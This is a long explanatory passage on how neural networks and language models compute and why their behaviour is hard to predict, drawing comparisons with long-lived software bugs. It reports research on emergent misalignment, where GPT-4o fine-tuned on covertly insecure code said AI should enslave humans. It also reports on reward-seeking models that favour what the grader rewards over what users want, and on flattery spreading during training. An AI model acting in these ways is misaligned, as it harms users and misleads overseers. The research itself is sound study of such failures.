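The extra factor shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the procedures apart. When they reduced the second network to a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in its scores, compared with 75 percent for the clock formula. The network solved only 33 percent of the problems with one circle but 91 percent with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

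Changing a network's width or attention strength could abruptly switch it from one procedure to the other. Networks trained on the same data could also learn different procedures if they started from different random weights. Some networks ran several imperfect pizza procedures in parallel, and others learned something more complicated.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that all these networks follow one algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, each frequency in a network narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and only the right answer belongs to every group. In the 100 + 20 example, frequency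 14 can hardly rule out 15, but frequency 35 easily can.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) studied a very different kind of network. It trained a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, to do modular addition with images that represented the numbers. This model also learned periodic features and combined them using trigonometric identities.

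Whether one training procedure produces several mechanisms depends on how finely we describe them. The clock and the pizza are the same in that both combine partial clues from several frequencies. But their neurons compute different things from a and b, which makes the pizza, unlike the clock, weak on opposite pairs. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires the finer description.

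The unified account still lets researchers use the training procedure to make an informed guess about how the next network that learns modular addition will work, before anyone examines it. But they developed the account by analyzing many trained networks, and modular addition is a very simple task. Nobody has a comparable account of how language models write couplets.

### "It only predicts the next word"

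According to a popular argument, language models do only shallow word statistics because developers train them only to predict the next word. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, quote the researcher David Leslie, who wrote that these models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence". In the strongest version of the argument, which Beckmann and Queloz describe and reject, a language model works like the old n-gram models on a much larger scale. An n-gram model counts how often "dog" and "cat" follow "The best pet is a" in its training text and turns the counts into probabilities.

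Keller and Eisenmann reply, in a July 2026 review, that a simple objective doesn't imply simple processing. Evolution's objectives, staying alive and reproducing, are also simple, but they gave rise to much more complicated ones, such as defending territory and forming social bonds. A model can similarly develop complex intermediate goals and representations because they help it predict text.

Beckmann and Queloz give a concrete reason to expect this. People refer to the Golden Gate Bridge in hundreds of languages and with many different descriptions, and a model predicts what comes next better if it connects all of these to the same thing. So training a model to predict words favors having a feature for the bridge, even though nobody specified one.

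The comparison with evolution shows only that complex processing is possible. Evolution also produced bacteria, which survive and reproduce without social bonds. Someone has to examine a particular model to find out what training produced in it.

Training rewarded the modular addition network only for predicting one token, the answer. The network still solved nearly all the problems it hadn't seen in training. It couldn't have done this by counting how often each answer followed a pair of numbers, because those pairs never appeared in training. Statistics about single numbers wouldn't have helped either, because across all the problems each number appears equally often with every possible answer. The cipher experiment gives similar evidence about a real language model. GPT-4 did worse when the answer was an unlikely sequence of words, so its training objective did affect its performance.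 But it still got 13 percent of those answers right, even though word statistics would have favored different ones.

Beckmann and Queloz cite research showing that language models memorise passages word for word, learn n-gram statistics and rely on crude rules of thumb. They argue that these shallow methods coexist with more sophisticated ones in the same model, so the useful question is which kind the model uses for a given task. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) criticises both people who treat next-token prediction as proof that models have no access to meaning and people who take fluent answers as evidence of a humanlike mind.

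Emily Bender and colleagues gave sceptics their best-known phrase in 2021, when they called language models "stochastic parrots". They meant it as a warning against inferring understanding from fluent language alone, since the training doesn't connect words to the world and to other people in the way human language use does. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), people sometimes read the phrase as denying that the models have any learned internal structure. The warning is a fair point about the training, but it doesn't settle what the models compute internally.

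The premise of the argument is also out of date for chatbots, whose training now includes reinforcement learning.

### Insecure code

Researchers sometimes know exactly what they changed in training and still don't foresee the result. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), later published in Nature, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant provides code with a security flaw without disclosing it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming.

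On a selected set of eight such questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions, and models the team trained on secure code almost never did. In another control, the training examples kept the insecure code, but the user asked for it for a computer security class. This nearly eliminated the effect, so the flawed code alone can't have caused it. The team suggests that the intention implied by the examples makes the difference, since only the original set shows an assistant secretly harming its user.

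Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected.

The result makes some sense in hindsight. Gradient descent favours any change to the weights that makes the insecure code more probable. One such change makes the model worse at security. Another makes it act more like a character who would sabotage someone's program, which also affects its answers on other subjects. Both changes lower the loss, and nothing in the loss specifies which one the developers want. The controls fit this explanation, but someone who had read only the training code and the 6,000 examples could not have predicted a rate of 20 percent rather than zero.

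### Watching a model while it trains

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, thinks researchers spend too much effort on trained models. In a 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she adapts a remark by the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, saying that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of stochastic gradient descent. She says that most researchers ask how a model works, but that asking why it works that way is more important for predicting its future behaviour.

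Saphra gives the example of image classifiers, which often contain neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. When researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, the networks performed better, though someone who looked only at the finished network would naturally conclude that it needs them. Saphra compares these neurons to vestigial organs, which developed early and may no longer do anything useful.

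Zhong and colleagues found something similar in their pizza network, which had three main circles and three extra ones. The main circles alone could solve 99.7 percent of the problems, and the extra circles alone only 16.7 percent. Pairs of numbers that were nearly opposite on the main circles were close together on the extra ones. The team suspects that the extra circles formed early to handle pairs that the main circles handled poorly, and that weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights during training, later made them almost irrelevant. They were still visible in the finished network's weights, so anyone who counted the circles without testing them would have counted twice as many as the network needed for nearly all the problems.

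Researchers can also check whether a structure and an ability appear at about the same time during training. Saphra says that in one kind of language model, an internal structure developed just before the model quickly got better at some difficult points of grammar. This timing is better evidence that the structure contributes to the ability than finding the structure in the trained model, though two things can appear together without one causing the other.

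Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the clock to follow grokking as it happened. At each stage of training they removed every frequency except the five important ones and measured the loss, then removed only those five and measured it again. Both measurements changed gradually long before the network's performance on unseen problems jumped. The network first memorised the training problems, then slowly built up the clock alongside the memorised answers, and finally weight decay removed the memorised answers. The jump came in this last stage, when the clock was already in place. But the team could make these measurements only because they had already worked out the finished network's mechanism, which suggests that Saphra's approach complements the usual one more than it replaces it.

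Saphra also wants researchers to compare many training runs. Small accidents early in training can permanently change how a model develops, and most research doesn't account for this. If a structure and a behaviour appear together across many runs that differ only in their random starting point, they are probably connected.

Ziqian Zhong, the first author of the pizza paper, ran an extreme version of this experiment. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (2026), Zhong trained a small Qwen model with reinforcement learning 60 times, letting the model choose its own reward, from 0 to 9, after each answer. All the runs started from the same model and used the same order of prompts, but half used one wording of the request for a reward and half used another. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen. Afterwards, some versions identified themselves as Llama-3 or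 as the Guardian Angel of China, some claimed to have feelings, and some produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. Zhong calls this a toy project, and a self-chosen reward leaves far more to chance than a reward for correct answers. Still, someone who knew everything about the procedure except the random numbers could not have predicted which persona a given run would produce.

Outsiders can seldom make such comparisons for large models, because they rarely see the intermediate versions, let alone more than one training run.

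### Predicting traits

Some researchers now try to calculate which traits a round of training will strengthen. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. Give every possible response a score s for how strongly it shows some trait. Let ω be the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before it. If the scores themselves stay fixed, the average level T of the trait changes by:

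change in T = Cov(ω, s)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the responses that became more probable tend to show the trait. Suppose a model has four equally likely responses, two of which flatter the user. Training changes the probabilities of the flattering responses to 0.35 and 0.25, and of the others to 0.25 and 0.15. The values of ω are then 1.4, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.6, the covariance is 0.1, and the share of flattering responses rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The reward may have had nothing to do with flattery. If it favored correct responses, and flattering responses happened to be correct more often, flattery would become more common along with correctness, which Soubki and colleagues call hitchhiking.

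They tested this on a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters. It answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions whose prompts included a hint, such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The share of correct hints varied across runs from 10 to 90 percent. When at least half of the training hints were correct, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. The covariance, estimated from sampled responses, closely tracked the measured change throughout training.

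The equation is true by definition, which makes that close match less impressive. Calculating ω requires the model's probabilities after the training step, so the equation accounts for a change that has already happened. Researchers could use it to detect a trait that is spreading unnoticed during a run, which would be valuable, but they couldn't use it to predict the trait from the training procedure alone. Soubki and colleagues also propose hitchhiking as an explanation for emergent misalignment, but their experiments measured other traits, and Betley and colleagues had used fine-tuning on fixed examples, not reinforcement learning.

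In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework meant to measure the separate pressures in reinforcement learning that make a trait more or less common. Developers could then remove the pressures that favour misaligned traits. One of its predictions is that, with the same amount of computing power, training on more varied tasks favours strategies that work everywhere, such as working out what the grader wants.

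*Physics of RL*, an earlier post from the same line of research, explains this with a toy model. On a single task, a model can learn habits that work without considering how the task is graded, and these habits may dominate if the model learns them quickly. But habits for one task help little with another, while thinking about the grader may help with all of them. Each additional task therefore strengthens thinking about the grader a bit more, and beyond a certain number of tasks it dominates even if it was very rare at the start. The post states the assumptions this requires, including that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that getting better at one kind of attempt doesn't help with the other.

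The early evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI used invented documents to teach versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that their grader would reward one thing and their users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and found no such effect. This was a small project for a training course, and the two models differ in size, data and the amount of reinforcement learning, so the results don't contradict each other. They suggest that "reinforcement learning with checkable answers" is too coarse a description of a training recipe to predict whether a model will seek reward.

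Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning changes a model internally. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a fixed set of features through training and found small, gradual changes, mostly in late layers and in features related to formatting. Adjusting those features by hand recovered around 80 percent of the improvement from training, which suggests that the training mainly brought out abilities the model already had. Other researchers argue that reinforcement learning teaches models to reason in new ways. Tracking a fixed set of features is poorly suited to settling the disagreement, because it could easily miss features that formed during training.

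## What long-lived software bugs show

Even a program of fewer than 20 lines can do things its programmer doesn't know about. People rely on software anyway, so some see nothing special in the makers of a language model being unable to fully explain it.

### A negative midpoint

Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list much as a person finds a name in a phone book. The program looks at the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain the target, and repeats. It needs only about 30 looks to search a billion entries. To find the middle, many versions add the lowest and highest remaining positions and divide by two:

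mid = (low + high) / 2

Joshua Bloch, a software engineer, wrote such a version for Java's standard library. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006), his post on Google's research blog, explains why this line is wrong. Java stores the positions as 32-bit integers, which run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. A sum past the top of that range wraps round to the bottom, like the odometer of an old car.

Suppose a program searches between positions 1,200,000,000 and 1,500,000,000 of a very long list. Their sum should be 2,700,000,000, which is too large, so the computer in effect subtracts 2^32 (4,294,967,296) and gets −1,594,967,296. Half of that is −797,483,648, and no list has an entry at a negative position. A Java program then stops with an error, and a C program may behave unpredictably.

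The fault was in Java's library for about nine years before it broke someone's program, and it had been in Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* for two decades. Bentley had tested the textbook program and proved it correct, and he knew that binary search was easy to get wrong. He had once asked Bloch and the other new doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon to write one, and then showed them that most of their attempts were broken.

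Testing did not reveal the fault because it only appears in lists of roughly a billion entries or more, which nobody had in the 1980s. Bentley's proof did not rule it out because he assumed that the line computes an average, which is true for mathematical integers but not always for computer integers. Programmers have since argued about whether to blame the algorithm or the integer type, as noted in Academia Sinica's survey of binary search.

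The repair is short:

mid = low + (high − low) / 2

In the example, this gives 1,200,000,000 + 150,000,000, or 1,350,000,000. No number in the calculation is larger than "high", so it can't overflow, however long the list is. Bloch also proposed a fix for C, which he corrected in 2008 after an engineer at Nokia noticed that the C standard didn't guarantee it would work.

Bentley and Bloch were wrong about what the program did with some inputs, even though they knew the algorithm and could say what each line was for. The text of a program determines its behaviour on every possible input, but people can test only a few. They have to reason about the rest, and they may not notice what they are assuming.

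### How long flaws last

Nine years is not unusual. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, studied 5,914 security flaws that developers had found and fixed in 11 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. They used each project's history of changes to estimate how long the flaw had been there. These are the results for six of the projects:

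| Project | What it is | Average lifetime (years) | Median lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | The browser code behind Google Chrome | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| FFmpeg | Video and audio library | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Firefox | Web browser | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux kernel | Core of the Linux operating system | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| OpenSSL | Encryption library | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Tcpdump | Tool for inspecting network traffic | 8.7 | 8.9 |
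| All flaws in the study | | 4.1 | 3.0 |

The estimate for a single flaw can easily be off by two years or more. The averages are more reliable, because the team checked its method against 1,171 flaws of known origin and overestimated their average lifetime by only about four months.

The flaws that developers fixed also got older over time, by about 43 days per year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that developers kept adding flaws at least as fast as they removed them. A more hopeful one is that developers were running out of new flaws and working through the old ones, but then the spread of lifetimes should have changed shape, and it didn't.

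Ordinary bugs don't last as long as security flaws. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, analysed 125,183 bugs in the Linux kernel and found an average lifetime of 2.1 years and a median of 0.7 years. About 4 percent lasted more than ten years. The analysis relies on a tag developers use to name the change that caused a bug, and only about 28 percent of fixes have one.

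One of the bugs lasted 19 years. In August 2006 a developer fixed a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever. The fix left out a single comparison, so the kernel sometimes miscounted the users of a piece of memory and never freed it. To see the problem, someone had to run a particular test repeatedly for about 20 minutes, and apparently nobody did until 2025.

Many flaws build up over several changes to the code, each of which may look reasonable to the person who makes it. Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues (2023), in *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, found that it took at least four changes, on average, to create a vulnerability.

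All three studies count only flaws that somebody eventually found, so they can't show how long the others last. In 2026 AI models began to find many of the others. In April of that year Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) explains a few of them in detail. Developers had patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws by then, so outsiders could check very few of them. Professional security contractors reviewed 198 of the reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of cases.

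The oldest of these flaws lasted 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. In 1998 its developers added a feature that lets one computer tell another which stretches of data have arrived. The code checked that the end of each stretch was within the allowed range but did not check the start. This was harmless by itself, but the code also compared positions by subtracting one 32-bit number from another. That subtraction gives the wrong result when the two numbers are about two billion apart, for the same reason as the sum in the binary search. A position could then count as both before and after the same data. The programmers had good reason to think this impossible, and when it happened the machine crashed.

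The FFmpeg library, which many video services use, keeps a table of which slice of a video frame each block of the picture belongs to. From 2003, it used the number 65,535 in this table to mean "no slice yet". Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, but the code allowed a frame to have enough for one to be numbered 65,535. When developers reorganised the code in 2010, this oddity became a security flaw. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw. None of those runs had involved a slice numbered 65,535.

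Mythos Preview found these flaws by reading the source code, guessing what might be wrong and running the program to check. This method suits source code because a reader can compare what a line does with what it is evidently meant to do.

### What a proof can settle

People sometimes claim that complete knowledge of software is mathematically impossible, citing a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem is about properties of what a program computes, such as "answers 7 to every input". If some programs have a given property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the program has that property.

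The reason comes from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will finish. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for whether a program answers 7 to every input. They could take any program P and write a new one that runs P, ignores its output, and then answers 7. The new program answers 7 exactly when P finishes, so the checker would let them decide whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

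Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular program. The theorem also allows programs unlimited time and memory. A transformer performs a fixed number of operations to predict a token from a text of a given length, so it always finishes, and the length of the text is limited. In principle, someone could check a property of its next-token predictions by trying every input, but in practice there are far too many. Even Open-1B's vocabulary allows more than 10^51 possible ten-token prompts. Rice's theorem has more bearing on an agent that can write and run programs with no time limit.

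A proof can cover more inputs than anyone could test. The best-known example is seL4, the kernel of a small operating system. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do what its specification requires, whatever the input. Unlike Bentley's proof, theirs dealt with the machine's actual integers, so it rules out mistakes like the one in the binary search.

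The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years and ran to some 200,000 lines, while the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code. Klein and colleagues assumed that the processor, the compiler and a few hundred lines of low-level code worked correctly, though later work removed the compiler from this list for some processors. The specification could also leave out something that users need. With great effort, the proof narrowed the gap between reading a program and knowing what it does, but it moved some of the remaining doubt to the assumptions.

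Researchers have proved things about neural networks too. In 2017 a team at Stanford proved several properties of small networks, each with 300 neurons, for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The proofs were possible because the inputs were quantities such as distance and speed, so the team could state what a network should do when another aircraft was far away, which nobody can do for a language model and every text it might receive.

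### Bugs in training and serving

Knowing the training procedure usually means knowing what the developers meant to do. But a training program is software too, and it can have bugs.

One long-lived bug affected gradient accumulation, which is used because a whole batch of training text often doesn't fit in a processor's memory. The program splits the batch into pieces, adds up their gradients, and updates the weights only at the end. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* gives the example of a batch of 32 texts split into four pieces of eight. The result should be the same as processing all 32 texts at once.

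Many popular training libraries computed the average loss for each piece of a batch and then averaged those averages, which is wrong if the pieces have different lengths. Suppose one piece has 10 tokens with an average loss of 4, and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 2. The correct average is (40 + 180) / 100, or 2.2, but the faulty calculation gives (4 + 2) / 2, or 3. The gradients are wrong in the same way, so each token in the short piece influences the weights nine times as much as a token in the long one. BestHub's *Why Gradient Accumulation Isn’t Always Equivalent to Large‑Batch Training for LLMs* explains that the program should add up the losses from all the pieces and divide once, by the total number of tokens.

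In *Bugs in LLM Training*, Daniel and Michael Han (2024) announced a fix in October on behalf of their company, Unsloth. They called the error universal and wrote that it affected pretraining as well as fine-tuning. In a Reddit post a few days later, danielhanchen (2024) wrote more cautiously that "most trainers" had done the calculation incorrectly. The large AI companies mostly use private code, so outsiders don't know whether their models were affected. According to Plushcap's summary of the announcement, someone had first identified the problem in 2021. A related mistake turned up later in DeepSpeed, another widely used library. *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation* corrects a case in which the program scaled the gradient from one part of a loss but not from the other.

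A training run with this error doesn't crash. The loss goes down and the model learns, so there is little to alert anyone. A team that published its recipe in good faith may therefore have described a slightly different objective from the one it used to train its model.

The programs that run a finished model can also go wrong. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults, none of them in the weights.

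Anthropic's public record of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the earliest bug began on August 5 and lasted a month. The company's system had started sending some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8 percent of requests to the model Sonnet 4 at first, but after a routine change in how the system distributed its load, the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour of August 31. Meanwhile, a wrong setting on other servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers.

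The remaining fault was harder to find. Before picking a token, the program finds the most probable candidates, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this. A bug in the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, sometimes made this method lose the most probable token. In December 2024 engineers had written a workaround for what looked like a smaller problem, and it happened to hide this one. In August they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The bug then appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

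Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who noticed that the company's test for the compiler bug printed the outputs without checking them.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had similar problems in the spring of 2026. Anthropic again found three causes, including an instruction to be less wordy that made the model worse at writing code. At first, neither its staff's use of the tool nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. According to InfoQ (2026), this was partly because the staff were using different versions from the public's, one bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and the evaluations were too narrow to detect a 3 percent drop in quality.

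The engineers could deal with these faults without understanding how Claude works because they knew what each piece of code around the model was for. For example, a program meant to find the most probable tokens has obviously failed if it drops the most probable one.

### Repairing a line and repairing an answer

The comparison with software starts to break down when the fault is in the weights.

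The variable in Bloch's program is called "mid" because a programmer wanted it to hold the midpoint. The name, the comments and the textbook record what the line is for, and the bug is the difference between that purpose and what the line does. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, has eight billion weights, and nobody chose any of them for a purpose. They have no names or comments, and unlike the numbers in Deep Blue, they have no meaning that an engineer could look up.

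Transluce's researchers corrected this model's answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9 by suppressing activations for dates and Bible verses. Their repair was impressive, but very different from Bloch's. Bloch changed one line, and a short argument shows that the new line gives the right midpoint for every list. Transluce's researchers could only find out which other answers their change would affect by trying them.

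Suppressing the activations that spoil the arithmetic might well make some other answers worse. The model may need them for questions about the order of Bible verses or software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. No specification defines what these neurons should do, so it isn't clear that they are faulty. The mistake may lie in another part of the model that should have kept them from activating on a question about decimals.

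Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, repaired nearly the same mistake in a different part of the same model. Llama 3.1 8B answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.8 when the question is in one format, but compares them correctly in a simpler format. Sandoval copied the outputs of the attention heads in layer 10 from a run with the simpler format into a run with the other, and the model then answered correctly. Copying the outputs of layer 9 or layer 11 didn't work.

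This result needs some caution. Sandoval reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, but the settings made the model choose the most probable token every time, so the trials were more or less the same trial repeated. The model got two of the study's five pairs of numbers wrong, and the repair worked on one of them but failed on the other, 10.9 and 10.11. Sandoval also reports that any eight of the even-numbered heads are enough and that the odd-numbered ones are useless. This would be a strange coincidence, since the architecture doesn't treat odd- and even-numbered heads differently, and another team needs to replicate the finding before anyone relies on it.

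Even if both repairs work, it is hard to say whether either one removes the cause of the mistake or only compensates for it. One changes what certain neurons contribute, and the other changes what attention heads pass on. Programmers have this problem too. Anthropic's engineers thought they had fixed the cause of their dropped tokens when they had only been hiding it. But they could eventually tell the difference, because they could check each operation against what it was meant to compute.

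A fairer comparison might be with software without its source code. Outsiders have only the machine instructions, with none of the programmer's names or comments, but reverse engineers can still work out what such programs do. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can do this too. Someone with a model's weights is in a similar position, and many interpretability researchers think of their work as reverse engineering. But a reverse engineer knows there was a design to recover, while nobody knows in advance how much of a trained network has anything like a design. Even when there is a design, knowing that may not be enough to recover it, as neuroscientists found when they tried their usual methods on a simple microprocessor.

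### The argument from aspirin

The sceptic can use examples from outside software to argue that people need not fully understand language models before using them. Steam engines pumped water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of thermodynamics. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and John Vane worked out how it relieves pain in 1971. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still disagree about exactly how they make people unconscious. If people had waited until they fully understood a technology before using it, the sceptic argues, they would have had to do without most of medicine.

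The comparison with ordinary software is a correct reply to anyone who demands complete understanding of language models. Bentley did not completely understand his own binary search, and most of the world's servers run on a kernel with bugs that nobody has found yet. Almost nothing complicated is fully understood, so a lack of full understanding is not by itself a reason for alarm.

But the phrase covers very different amounts of ignorance. The developers of the Linux kernel can say what nearly every function in it is for, and they can usually trace a failure to particular lines, even when the bug has gone unnoticed for 19 years. Researchers who study language models can partly explain a few behaviours, such as how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds a rhyme, but they don't know what most of the weights contribute.

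The lack of a specification seems more like a difference in kind. Developers publish documents about how their models should behave, and testers can compare a model's answers with them. But these documents don't specify what any particular neuron should do, so there is nothing to check the neuron against. Reviewers can find a flaw in OpenBSD by rereading its code because the code was written to do something specific. Someone reading a model's weights has to work out what a part does before they can ask whether it does it properly.

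Aspirin is a better comparison than Linux because the human body, like a language model, has no written specification. Doctors trusted aspirin because it had helped many patients and harmed few. This is good evidence, and much of the trust in language models rests on the same kind. But it is most reliable when the product stays the same. Aspirin is still the molecule it was in 1899, while AI companies replace their models every few months. Even a modest amount of extra training can change a model in unexpected ways, as fine-tuning on insecure code did to GPT-4o.

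People can also miss things despite long experience. Doctors gave aspirin to children for about 80 years before studies in the early 1980s linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that can be fatal. A bug that appears only in lists of a billion entries can be missed in a similar way. But it is far easier to experiment on a language model than on a patient. Developers can run millions of tests a day, record every activation and undo any change they make.

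The sceptic is right that people can reasonably use a system they only half understand if they have tested it under the conditions in which they will use it and can live with the failures that testing missed. A chatbot that suggests recipes often meets these conditions, but it is much less clear that a system whose rare failures could kill people does. For the most critical software on an airliner, regulators expect developers to trace the code to written requirements and account for any code that doesn't serve one, which the developers of a language model couldn't do for even a single layer.

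## Choosing the parts in which to describe the computation

Before researchers can describe a mechanism in a language model, they have to decide what parts it consists of. A programmer can explain software in terms of its functions and variables because somebody divided the program into those parts while writing it. A language model's architecture provides layers, attention heads and neurons, but nobody assigned steps of the computation to them, and training may spread one step over many neurons or make one neuron contribute to several steps.

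The choice of parts affects how easy a computation is to describe and understand. The network that adds numbers modulo 113 has 512 neurons, and a list of what activates each one would be long and hard to understand. Nanda and colleagues could state the procedure in a few lines because they chose ten waves as their parts, each a weighted sum of many neurons. Nobody knows in advance what the right parts are for a language model.

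### Neurons with several jobs

Neurons are the obvious parts to start with. The model applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so a neuron is a real unit of the computation, while a weighted sum of neurons may just be something a researcher made up.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. In InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and the requests a web browser sends to a server. Someone who knows only that this neuron is active can't tell whether the model is processing Korean text or a bibliography, so an explanation built out of such neurons would be very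 hard to follow.

### Three features in two dimensions

For several years the leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons because unrelated features share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can learn to do this.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons but needs to store three features. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two:

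first feature: (1, 0)

second feature: (−0.5, 0.87)

third feature: (−0.5, −0.87)

When a feature is present, the two neurons take on the values in its direction. The next layer detects features by taking the dot product of the neurons' values with each direction, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The dot product of a direction with itself is 1. The dot product of the first and second directions is (1 × −0.5) + (0 × 0.87), or −0.5, and the other pairs give the same result. So each feature that is present adds an error of −0.5, called interference, to the readings for the other two.

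A threshold gets rid of it. The function ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers alone:

| Features present | Values of the two neurons | Readings | Readings after the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Second | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

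Two neurons can store three features perfectly if only one is present at a time. If two are present, both come out at half strength, and if all three are present, the information is lost. So this only works if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. Elhage and colleagues found the same thing when they trained networks to store five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when features were often present, but stored more when they were rare.

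A real layer has many more dimensions. Each layer of Open-1B has 5,632 neurons, and two random unit vectors in a space with that many dimensions typically have a dot product of only about 0.013 in magnitude. A layer could therefore hold far more than 5,632 features with little interference between any two.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and one neuron's activation is the sum of the features while the other's is their difference. Both neurons are polysemantic because each responds to both features, but there is no superposition because the layer has no more features than neurons. Adding the two activations and halving the result recovers the first feature exactly.

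Bricken and colleagues give an example with just one neuron, which can only be on or off. Four kinds of text are equally common, and each has its own next word. If the neuron is on for only one kind, the model can predict that kind's next word with certainty, but for the rest it can only assign equal probability to three words. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is on for two kinds, the model always assigns equal probability to two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to more than one kind of text. Anthropic's researchers had tried to get neurons that each respond to one kind by training models in which very few neurons could be active at once. They gave up on that approach because of this argument and their failed experiments.

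### Training a sparse autoencoder

If features really are in superposition, researchers have to find the directions before they can use them as parts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for them. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, roughly as follows:

1. They ran the transformer on a lot of text and recorded the activations of its 512 neurons on 8 billion tokens.
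2. For each set of 512 activations, the autoencoder's first half computed a strength for each of 4,096 possible features. Each strength was a weighted sum of the activations, with negative results set to zero.
3. The second half tried to rebuild the 512 activations. It multiplied each feature's direction by its strength and added everything up.
4. Gradient descent adjusted the weights of both halves to reduce a loss with two terms, the squared error of the reconstruction and a penalty on the total strength of all the features.
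5. From time to time they looked for features that had stopped activating and reset them to match activations that the autoencoder was rebuilding badly.

In symbols, with x for the activations, f for the strengths, d for the directions and b for a constant:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + ...

loss = (reconstruction error)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + ...)

The researchers choose λ, and a larger value makes fewer features active on each token but worsens the reconstruction. They don't specify the features in advance, so they have to name each one by looking at the texts that activate it.

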